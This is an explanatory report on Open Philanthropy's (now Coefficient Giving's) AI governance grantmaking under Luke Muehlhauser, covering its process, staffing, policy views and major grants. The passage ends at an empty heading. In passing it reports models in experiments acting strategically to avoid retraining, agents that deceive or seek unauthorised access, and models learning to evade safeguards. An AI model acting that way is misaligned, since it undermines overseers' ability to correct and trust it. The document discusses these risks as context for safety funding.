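# Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grantmaking under Luke Muehlhauser

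## What is this grant program, and how does it decide what to fund?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a US organisation that finds and recommends grants on behalf of very wealthy donors. It began funding work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in 2015. Part of that funding goes to AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape the effects of developing and using AI. Luke Muehlhauser led the AI governance work for years. His team directed more than $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advert from spring 2026 ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks). That makes the team one of the largest philanthropic funders of policy for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

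### The organisation and its donors

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It formally became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), but for most of its history its staff worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

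Open Philanthropy was slow to attract outside money. In 2019 Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, agreed to contribute about $5 million a year initially for longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky still described close partnerships of that kind as rare (Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*). By 2024 donors other than Good Ventures were giving over $100 million a year through the organisation, and the figure more than doubled in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Most of this went to global health, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, so it does not amount to a broad donor base for the AI governance grants. Those grants do have other potential backers, as more than twenty philanthropists had asked to hear about grants in this area, according to the program's open call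 for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly because many outsiders confused it with Good Ventures. Staff also felt that the word "Open" no longer fit. In its early years, the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice it acknowledges did not scale. With the new name, the old programs became funds that other donors can join, and each fund now shows its own featured grants instead of sharing one database. The AI fund is called Navigating Transformative AI. The organisation uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

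Within AI, the organisation separates technical safety from governance. Technical grants pay for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, or on containing them if they don't. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, received $36.6 million of this funding in November 2025. Governance grants support research into what good governance would look like and practical efforts to get companies and governments to adopt it, as Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. The two areas overlap in places. For example, the governance team funds the technical work of testing models for dangerous abilities, because rules that depend on such tests are not much use without them.

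### Muehlhauser and his team

Before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI. He was a research analyst and then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before he became head of AI governance. His Coefficient Giving staff biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists animal consciousness and forecasting among the topics he researched.

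Muehlhauser probably took over the governance grants in 2019 or 2020. In 2018 he was running a year-long drive to recruit research analysts, which ended with five hires (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*). Late in 2020 he wrote the organisation's public summary of its governance grants, and in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) he referred to that work as something "which I lead". The grantmaking itself is older. In Karnofsky's review of 2018, the year's largest recommendation on AI was a five-year grant to launch a policy centre at Georgetown University.

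The 2026 job advert does not list a headcount for Muehlhauser's team, so its size can only be guessed roughly. Across the catastrophic-risk division, each grantmaker accounted for more than $10 million a year on average. If the governance team was near that average, $140 million would mean at most fourteen grantmakers.

Coefficient Giving's short biographies *Trevor Levin*, *Julian Hazell*, *Nick Gabrieli* and *Catherine Brewer* describe four of the program's staff. Levin joined in June 2023 and worked on US policy. Hazell followed in August 2023, Gabrieli in May 2024 and Brewer in July 2024. Several were near the start of their careers, and three of the four had been summer fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that the program funds. Hazell left in early 2026 for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. Alex Lawsen also joined in August 2023 and works on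 the governance of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *Alex Lawsen* places him in a sister team, Short Timelines Special Projects, which concentrates on projects that would matter most if transformative AI came soon, so some of the organisation's governance work has been done outside Muehlhauser's team.

### From application to grant

Coefficient Giving chooses causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much difference more money could make. When choosing grants within global health, staff can estimate the benefit per dollar. Nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, so Coefficient Giving says that in such areas staff rely on qualitative comparisons, rankings of grants against one another, and intermediate goals such as a particular law. For some of these goals, it is unclear whether success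 would do good or harm overall, a problem Muehlhauser calls sign uncertainty. Funding decisions therefore depend heavily on the judgement of individual grantmakers.

Usually a grantmaker finds the grantee. The open call worked the other way round. It was running by October 2024 and closed on 25 January 2026, and anyone in any country could apply, in six subject areas:

- **Technical AI governance:** tools that make rules workable, such as model evaluations, better security for trained models, and compute governance, which uses control over or knowledge of advanced chips and data centres to govern AI.
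- **Policy development:** proposals for governments, with enough detail for officials to debate them and carry them out.
- **Frontier company policy:** practices that leading AI companies could adopt or that a law could require, such as incident reporting and outside audits.
- **International AI governance:** routes to agreement and cooperation between the key states.
- **Law:** questions such as liability and antitrust, and help with drafting.
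- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and how soon and how fast the technology could advance.

Applicants began with an expression of interest, a form that should take no more than an hour. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks and mostly gave no feedback. At this stage, they mainly considered whether the project had a plausible way of making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, whether the applicant had done similar work or at least shown promise, and whether the applicant showed good strategic judgement, including a sense of which problems are big and which are small. Those who passed filled in a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether a grantmaker would investigate. The fuller review also considered cost-effectiveness and risk. A risky project could still be funded, provided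 the applicant knew which risks mattered most.

The investigation takes most of the time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, it typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and complex grants need four to six months. The grantmaker may also help shape the grant during this period. Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that an investigator may ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, tie the second half of the money to milestones, or push the applicant to be more ambitious.

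An investigator who still likes the project writes up the case for a manager and the senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. The organisation calls their approval "conditional", but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid. The remaining steps are legal. The company that employs most of the staff does not generally pay grants itself, so it recommends them to a body that can, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body runs its own checks and gives formal approval. In 2024 the median wait for the money was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. In total, a US nonprofit with a simple project could expect to wait roughly three to five months from first form to payment.

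First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The organisation thought other funders should ideally support smaller projects, and it set a higher bar for general support, which recipients may spend as they see fit. Supervision is light during the grant. Most grantees owe no written reports, and the grantmaker checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. Staff look more closely at renewal, when they investigate again with results to assess, and they may offer much more money.

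### Why the open call closed

The call drew more applications than the staff could handle. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy kept it open but set a higher standard for applications, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this meant rejecting some that would previously have advanced.

The other complaint was that the right applications never came. Muehlhauser (2025) argued in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would help the world cope with transformative AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising proposals for them. His examples included policy work in important countries that funders had neglected, software to catch attempts to steal a model, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. The two complaints are broadly compatible, because people apply to do what they already know how to do.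 The call encouraged this a little by favouring applicants with a track record and discouraging plans for new organisations with broad aims.

Muehlhauser's remedy was what the staff call active grantmaking. The grantmaker identifies a project that would fill a gap, recruits a founder, and persuades that person to take the money and build it. This takes far more staff time than reading applications (passive grantmaking), and the organisation closed the call to free up some of that time. It still expected its total giving on AI governance to grow in 2026. By September 2026 it had a different kind of public call out again. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an appeal for founders to take on problems "that no one owns".

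### Are grantmakers scarce?

In the spring 2026 advert, the organisation said the division's biggest constraint was a shortage of staff, not money. At the time, the division expected to direct about $1 billion in a year across AI and biological risks.

Shortly after he left Coefficient Giving, Hazell argued at length that capital for AI safety grants was growing faster than the staff to evaluate them. He estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend these grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including program leaders and advisers. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60. By his rough count, Coefficient Giving's program staff had grown only 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. While he worked there, he regularly saw proposals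 that looked good enough to fund get rejected or sit in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them.

These numbers may be unreliable. Hazell calls the headcount a low-confidence estimate that took him twenty minutes, and the other evidence comes from an employer trying to hire. But he saw the queue himself, and the closing of the open call is consistent with it.

If good proposals fail because no one is available to read them, Open Philanthropy could investigate grants less. Twenty hours of an applicant's time and a write-up for senior leadership may be more scrutiny than the sums justify. Certain senior staff already have small pools for "discretionary" grants, which are faster because they skip the standard approval, and the organisation could enlarge those pools. It could also delegate, as it did in 2022 when it awarded $150 million to other funders to give away in areas they knew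 better. AI safety has other funders that could take on this role, some of which use part-time grantmakers.

Hazell answered part of this in the comments under his essay, after the writer Scott Alexander asked why funders didn't simply hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell said that experienced people who can manage others are scarcer, and that funders are wary of handing over authority. He explained that a manager can read a researcher's paper before it is shared, whereas a bad grant decision does more harm and is harder for a busy manager to catch. He also acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

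The objection seems right about the queue of proposals. A quick look at a decent proposal is better than no look unless harmful grants are common, which is difficult to rule out in governance, where it can be unclear whether a grant will help or harm. The objection is weaker against active grantmaking, because inventing an organisation and finding someone to run it can't be done with little effort. So part of the shortage results from Open Philanthropy's choice to do the kind of grantmaking that takes the most staff time.

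### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 the organisation split Muehlhauser's job. Caleb Watney became its first managing director of public policy and took charge of US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient Giving had backed early on. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney in order to hand over US policy, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the change was a demotion for Muehlhauser.

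Muehlhauser kept AI governance and international policy, and renamed his team accordingly. This implies that he keeps the rest of the old remit, including technical governance, strategic research and work with China. Both teams have recent hires. According to Coefficient Giving's pages *Ed Williams* and *Pavan Chima*, Williams, a former British civil servant who worked on AI data centres, is on Muehlhauser's team, and Chima, a former British diplomat, advises Watney's team.

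Watney's team has been recruiting grantmakers to work in person in Washington, each of whom is expected to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. They are to build bipartisan coalitions for AI governance that can outlast a change of government, according to Coefficient Giving's job listing *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which took applications until 2 August. Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants during the handover. The organisation hopes that Watney will be responsible for all of them "over time", but has not set a date.

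## What did Muehlhauser and his staff think AI governance needed, and how did that change?

In 2020 Muehlhauser did not know which laws or policies would make advanced AI safer, so the program mostly paid for research, advice and the training of people. By 2023 he had named twelve policies he tentatively favoured for the United States. In 2025 the organisation published a general plan, and by 2026 the staff were mainly worried that time was short. Muehlhauser wrote some texts on these views for Open Philanthropy and others only in his own name, and the two sets don't always agree.

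### A success story from the Cold War

In 2020, Muehlhauser began the organisation's first public account of its governance grants with the Soviet collapse. In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of nuclear material, and some of it seemed bound to reach terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote an influential report for it, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within about a month the senators had built a consensus for what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the effort had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

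Muehlhauser used the story to show how valuable policy work on a dangerous technology can be. He added that he was not comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for urgent arms control. In a later account that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Carter recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. Something like the act might therefore have passed anyway, and the foundations may deserve a little less credit than the story gives them.

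The nuclear case was also easier in one respect, because hardly anyone doubted that securing stray warheads was good. Muehlhauser could find few intermediate goals for AI that were so clearly good, and this sign uncertainty, about whether a goal would help or harm, made them hard to choose. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the danger, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, but it might also leave too little time for safety work.

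### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser illustrated this in a footnote with a hypothetical $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected benefit is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

Now suppose the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 each. The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but each dollar now buys half as much expected benefit as before.

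If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected benefit is 40 − 100*p* units, so it falls quickly as *p* rises. With illustrative numbers that are not Muehlhauser's, a 30% chance of harm leaves 10 units at $100,000 each, and a 40% chance leaves nothing. A 20% chance of harm would also cancel the whole benefit if the harm were 200 units.

Open Philanthropy wants every grant to meet some threshold of benefit per dollar, so a grant that would probably help can still fall short. It practises "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. That approach can tolerate many grants that do nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Muehlhauser said he ran into the problem more often in governance than in some of the organisation's other areas, such as technical AI alignment research.

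Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the footnote is only an illustration, but it helps explain why research came first. If researchers could pick out the harmful cases before the money was spent, the expected benefit in the second example would rise from 20 units back to 40.

The program therefore funded four kinds of work. Some grantees studied how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. Others did research and advocacy for the few goals that the staff already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high confidence that an AI system is safe. A third group of grants paid for field-building, such as scholarships and career advice, and a fourth paid for training and advising governments and companies. The last two kinds don't require the funder to choose the right law in advance, but they are a bet that better-informed people will choose well later.

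### Three bottlenecks

In 2021 Muehlhauser described the same problem more frankly, for readers who already knew effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He presented these views as his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that since about 2015 the organisation had struggled to find enough strong governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

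The first was a shortage of people who shared the program's longtermist aims. Muehlhauser guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, based on an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of respondents chose the long-term future as their top cause. Far fewer had the skills for governance work, and most of the program's governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, weren't longtermists.

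The second bottleneck, which made the first worse, was that the program didn't know what to ask those people to do. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little. They could not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier. More research could help, but the third bottleneck was that it was hard to define a project that would answer a longtermist's questions if the researcher wasn't thinking about them as a longtermist, so the program lacked people who could work out what its goals should be.

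He therefore advised individuals to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period when people would make the most important decisions about transformative AI, by building skills and a reputation, ideally in jobs of growing responsibility. He guessed that if such a period came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. Many of the decisions would fall to officials in the US, China and a few other places, to AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few chip firms.

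One commenter disagreed about the second bottleneck. Muehlhauser had warned that several people, himself included, had tried to find good intermediate goals without making it much clearer what to aim for. The commenter thought that almost nobody had tried properly. He had not seen the basic steps that planners take in other long-term fields, such as listing plausible goals, working through scenarios or running tabletop exercises. People at several research institutes had also told him that this kind of policy research wasn't happening. He hadn't found it especially hard himself. His own goal was for the people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make decisions when the time came, which led him to specific proposals such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

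Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making governments better informed. In some cases, the objection was more that it wouldn't be decisive than that it would do harm.

The commenter seems to have had the stronger case on some points. Private work can't persuade people who never see it, and outsiders can't check it or build on it. Some of the people who objected to his kind of goal doubted its importance more than they feared harm from it, so uncertainty about whether it would do good or harm may have been a smaller problem for that goal. The organisation later moved a long way towards it.

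### Twelve policies for the United States

Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, quoted his own earlier line about the difficulty of choosing goals, remarked that much had changed, and then listed goals. They fall into three rough groups:

- Control over models and chips. The government would restrict exports of frontier models, require a licence to develop them, track advanced chips and license large clusters of them, require security features on the chips, and make sure that someone could shut down a large cluster or training run quickly.
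- Duties for developers. Companies would have to protect their models from theft, test them with some help from an independent auditor, and report certain incidents, as airlines do. The law would also make clear when they are liable for harm.
- Support for safety work. The government would fund research on alignment, on understanding how models work, on evaluating them and on defensive information security. A narrow exemption from antitrust law would let rival companies cooperate on safety.

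Some of these depend on others. Security rules for frontier models are hard to enforce if the government does not know who is building the models, and a developer could evade the whole scheme by using chips it never declared.

Muehlhauser gave some reasons for now backing specific policies, but not a full argument. He thought the US generally regulates too much, but half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and he thought this justified ambitious regulation. Recent advances had also led many people to ask him for ideas, and he had seen how suddenly the political climate could shift.

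Muehlhauser still warned that any of the twelve ideas could do more harm than good, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that none was detailed enough to put into practice. He stressed that the opinions were not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, an AI company whose board he sat on, unpaid and without shares. The main change since 2020 was that he had become more willing to act on a guess.

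His way of choosing among guesses is clearest in a footnote on the policies he left out. He thought it more important to gain the *ability* to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it down immediately. He therefore gave little priority to measures that would only cause delay, such as denying AI developers the "fair use" defence in copyright law. He considered the existing US export controls on chips mixed but possibly necessary. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had seen no proposal for a new international agreement or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the US could first adopt an effective policy of its own and then persuade other countries to join. He also guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful, because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models.

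Within a year, Muehlhauser had gone from weakly favouring subsidies for US chipmaking and AI research to weakly opposing them, because they might bring transformative AI sooner. Governments were already spending money on such subsidies, but he was unsure whether they would do more good than harm, and said that more analysis could change his mind back.

The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and accepted some of it, provided that regulators applied it liberally. He strongly opposed the chip security features, which he said sounded like "a complete surveillance society" for computers and would drive activity underground. He also asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations but no cuts to the public subsidies that speed up AI. The surveillance objection is overstated, because the proposal covered cutting-edge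 chips and not ordinary computers, but monitoring and remote shutdown are still serious powers. The question about subsidies is fair, because Muehlhauser expressed doubts about them in a footnote but did not propose ending them.

When the forum user Lizka (2023) shared the list with effective altruists in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, two friendlier readers asked for more detail. One asked whether Open Philanthropy would publish its reasoning, and the other wanted a detailed post on each idea. These requests were reasonable, because Muehlhauser had said that the post shouldn't convince anyone, and without the arguments outsiders couldn't tell which of the twelve ideas were weakest.

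Parts of the list have since become law, though not all of them lasted. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made developers report on very large training runs and computing clusters, a step towards the tracking that Muehlhauser wanted, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration also dropped a rule from Biden's last days in office that restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* notes that the order and the Californian law both set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The antitrust idea had made less progress by July 2026, when Watney was still warning that legal uncertainty could stop AI companies from cooperating on safety.

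### The organisation's plan in 2025

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger, and his colleague Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 to explain why the early grants had gone to research, institutions and training. They thought the position had since improved. AI had advanced quickly, company leaders and prominent researchers now spoke openly of catastrophe, and models in experiments had behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Governments had also come to treat AI as a matter of national power. Berger and Oehlsen still saw substantial uncertainty about which policies would help, so they planned to test different approaches and adapt. They divided the work into three pillars.

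The first pillar is visibility, or knowing what AI systems can do and how they are likely to develop. AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they build it, so without testing, they might discover a dangerous ability only after millions of people have access. This pillar covers model evaluations, forecasting, journalism and efforts to inform the public.

Safeguards are measures that make the worst outcomes less likely. Some are technical, such as training methods and protection against theft. Others are policies, such as "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific protections if its models reach a defined level of danger, and bills that would require large developers to adopt certain safety practices. Capacity, the third pillar, means having enough skilled people and effective organisations in government, companies and universities to do all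 this.

Two of the pillars, better information and more capable institutions, are close to what the commenter had asked for in 2021. Both look useful whether AI turns out to need strict rules or light ones, so there is less uncertainty about whether they would help or harm than there is with most laws.

Berger and Oehlsen also wanted regulation to be proportionate to the danger. They often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and in practice they were sceptical of any rule that would not reduce the worst risks. This fits Muehlhauser's view that the US over-regulates. Their views fit his less closely on international competition. They thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states, whereas Muehlhauser in 2023 had leaned towards thinking that subsidies for American AI would do net harm. The two positions can be reconciled, since export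 controls protect a lead without directly speeding up research at home, but a funder that wants both a lead and more time will sometimes have to choose between them.

### What the staff wanted people to do

Hazell's lists show what these priorities meant for potential grant applicants. In late 2023, he talked to AI governance experts about gaps in the field and published the results in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), which described twelve kinds of people whose career moves Open Philanthropy might fund. They included a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia or TSMC, an information security specialist, a Washington policy professional with bipartisan experience, a lawyer who knew antitrust or liability, and an expert on standards.

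Muehlhauser's first bottleneck in 2021 was a shortage of longtermists. None of Hazell's profiles mentions longtermism. Several include an interest in the risks of AI, but they mainly describe skills, and many fit the policies Muehlhauser had listed eight months earlier. For example, the engineer could work on chip security, and the lawyer on liability or the antitrust exemption. Once the staff had some idea of which goals to pursue, they could look for specialists.

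In July 2025 Hazell shifted his focus from people to projects and listed ten that he wanted someone to start. He published the list on his Substack newsletter, again as his personal views. He admitted that he had no spreadsheet to estimate how far a grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that he wouldn't trust one if he had it.

Several of the ten would improve visibility. One organisation would look for AI agents that deceive or misbehave in real use, by studying anonymised logs or setting traps to see whether an agent tries to gain access it shouldn't have. Another would check whether the leading AI companies keep their safety promises, and perhaps grade the companies every quarter. Hazell also wanted a plan for spending $10 billion on AI safety, in case a government or a group of donors suddenly became willing to spend that much.

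He was least sure about building AI systems to audit AI companies. Such an auditor could check more often than people can, and the company could wipe its memory afterwards to protect trade secrets. But an attacker who compromised it could make it certify unsafe practices, and Hazell expected that security staff might refuse to let it in.

A reader questioned another of the ten, a communications firm for AI safety groups, arguing that groups for which communication matters should do it themselves. Coefficient Giving evidently still saw a gap, since in December 2025 it was recruiting a grantmaker to build up strategic communications across the AI governance field (Klemin 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*).

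### Shorter timelines in 2026

In a May 2026 hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the organisation attributed its move towards active grantmaking to shortening timelines for transformative AI. The projects it still wanted included better technology for verifying agreements on AI and a credible scorecard for AI companies. Hazell had asked for much the same scorecard ten months earlier.

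In the discussion under the appeal, Muehlhauser wrote that new hires on his team would probably spend most of their time on such projects and on developing strategies for particular areas, such as information security, strategic communications and "AI character". None of his twelve policies dealt with AI character. In 2021 he had advised people to spend years building credibility. That advice is harder to follow if the decisive period is about to start, though someone who took it then may now be in a useful job.

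The organisation also allows for transformative AI arriving later. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. Except for the short-timelines team, each of its AI teams has a theme, such as governance, and plans for a range of possible arrival dates.

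Watney, who is now taking over US policy, responds to uncertainty by favouring moves that keep options open. His *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) gives a recent example of expert opinion reversing. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers had wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people want. The emerging view is the opposite, because a model can also learn from that research how to evade safeguards. A law that locked in the earlier view would have been a mistake.

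Watney would therefore build institutions that can change course. He considers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI models, an easy case, and thinks it could do its job properly for about $84 million a year. He also expects Congress to do little for long periods and then a great deal at once, perhaps after a major cyberattack, and he wants detailed proposals ready for that moment.

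This makes his agenda broader than the 2025 one. Watney wants his team to engage with jobs, children's safety and the concentration of power as well as catastrophe, partly because the same Congress will legislate on all of them. Strengthening institutions is not clearly good, since a more capable government can also do more damage. Watney's list of things to build includes better congressional oversight of how the executive branch uses AI, which would help reduce that risk. He doesn't expect the steps to stay small. If evidence of danger starts to arrive quickly, he wants to be ready within a couple of years to support measures that would seem radical today.

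## Which institutions and compute governance work did the program pay for?

Most of the program's large published grants went to think tanks and university centres. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received about $102 million in three grants between 2019 and 2021, far more than any other institution in the table.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Investigator or recommender, where named |
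|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Fellows, research and meetings | Helen Toner |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch of the centre | Luke Muehlhauser |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | – |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | Luke Muehlhauser |
| Rethink Priorities | By March 2022 | $612,185 | Contract for governance research | Luke Muehlhauser |
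| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Research and training | – |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | – |
| GovAI | October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | – |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support | – |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | – |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | January 2024 | $2,916,898 | Salaries and running costs | – |
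| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | – |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training and research | Luke Muehlhauser |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Several initiatives | Luke Muehlhauser |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance | – |

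### What the figures leave out

Totals from the public database are lower bounds because some grants are published late or not at all. Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first, and it withholds a few grants whose publication could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Policy groups are more likely than malaria charities to work in such settings, so the gaps may be larger in this field than in others.

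Published amounts also change. Open Philanthropy listed GovAI's 2023 grant at $1.5 million after a March 2024 update. Good Ventures lists what is apparently the same grant at $3 million after a July 2024 update.

It is also hard to say which grants count as governance. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that had at least some governance purpose. He guessed that governance accounted for more than 90% of the work in 22 of them and less than 35% in 11. The rest, including a 2017 grant to OpenAI, fell in between.

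### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In 2019 Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing pressure to act on AI, and expected the effects of their actions to depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It therefore wanted officials to have good advisers before they needed them. Open Philanthropy also argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority. A country can be ahead and still suffer an accident, or get drawn into an arms race that makes striking first look attractive.

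Open Philanthropy supported CSET in large part because of its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that CSET might do harm by attracting regulators' attention too early. Muehlhauser's view of regulation had changed a good deal by 2023, when he was proposing licences for frontier models.

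Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's first director of data science, took over. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET, which raised its average support from $11 million a year under the founding grant to about $13 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, put the grant at $42 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

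By then CSET had published more than 120 reports, on subjects including military AI and robotics patents, with help from more than 70 student research assistants. Murdick, its director, told the newspaper that the centre had "actually been impacting how things are going", but he gave no example of a law or decision that CSET had changed.

CSET's semiconductor research may be the best example of the compute governance work the program funded. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explains why developers of advanced AI need specialised, cutting-edge chips and why so few countries can make them. Khan also recommended that the US and its allies restrict exports of the machines China would need to make such chips itself. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of both advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Khan later worked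 at the National Security Council.

The policy resembles the advice, but the idea was older than CSET. American officials had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling its most advanced chipmaking machine to China. CSET more likely gave officials details, such as which machines mattered and which allies made them, than the idea. If the research helped bring about the controls, that result fits poorly with the reasons for the grant, because export controls are mainly a way to stay ahead.

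### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The program backed GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, before GovAI was an independent organisation. Muehlhauser's list includes a 2017 grant to Yale for Dafoe's work, another in 2018 to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a 2020 grant to the same institute for GovAI.

Muehlhauser did not make every decision in this area. In another 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 for visits by three researchers, and a separate committee that reviewed effective altruist organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

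In December 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.5 million to GovAI for research and for a "talent pipeline" into the field. It recommended another $2.5 million in October 2024 and added $400,000 the next month. In February 2025 it gave about $3 million in general support and $441,613 for field-building, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million. Including a small workshop grant, GovAI's direct funding from 2020 to mid-2025 comes to at least $15 million, about $9 million of which came in the last nine months of that period.

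GovAI used that money for research and training, but the published grants don't show the split. On the research side, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for frontier models, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply, possibly including licences. The publishing and reporting duties in California's SB 53 are a mild version of some of these proposals. But many other people were proposing transparency rules by 2025, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that GovAI's work led to any of those duties.

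The effect of the training is easier to see, at least within the program itself. GovAI's fellowships have brought people into the field early in their careers, including three of the program's own grantmakers. This is good evidence that GovAI can find people the program wants to employ, but weaker evidence of the value of their work, because Open Philanthropy both paid for the training and hired them.

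### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

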